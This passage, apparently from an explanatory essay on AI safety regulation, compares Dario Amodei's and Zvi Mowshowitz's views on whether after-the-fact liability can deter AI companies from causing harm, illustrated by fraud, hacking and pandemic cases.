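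People who are harmed can sue afterwards. Amodei argues that new safety laws should not weaken this right, and that obeying them should not shield a company from liability for harm it carelessly causes. Mowshowitz agrees but thinks liability isn't enough on its own, because it doesn't give companies the right incentives. The three cases show why. A swindled pensioner may never find out which model wrote the email. A hacked company has lawyers and logs, and a fair chance of compensation. A pandemic that killed 10 million people would lead to a bill of $100 trillion, at $10 million a life, which is roughly the figure American agencies use. That is 80 times the $1.25 trillion valuation at which OpenAI was trying to raise money in December, so the threat of that bill can't deter the company any more than the threat of bankruptcy does.
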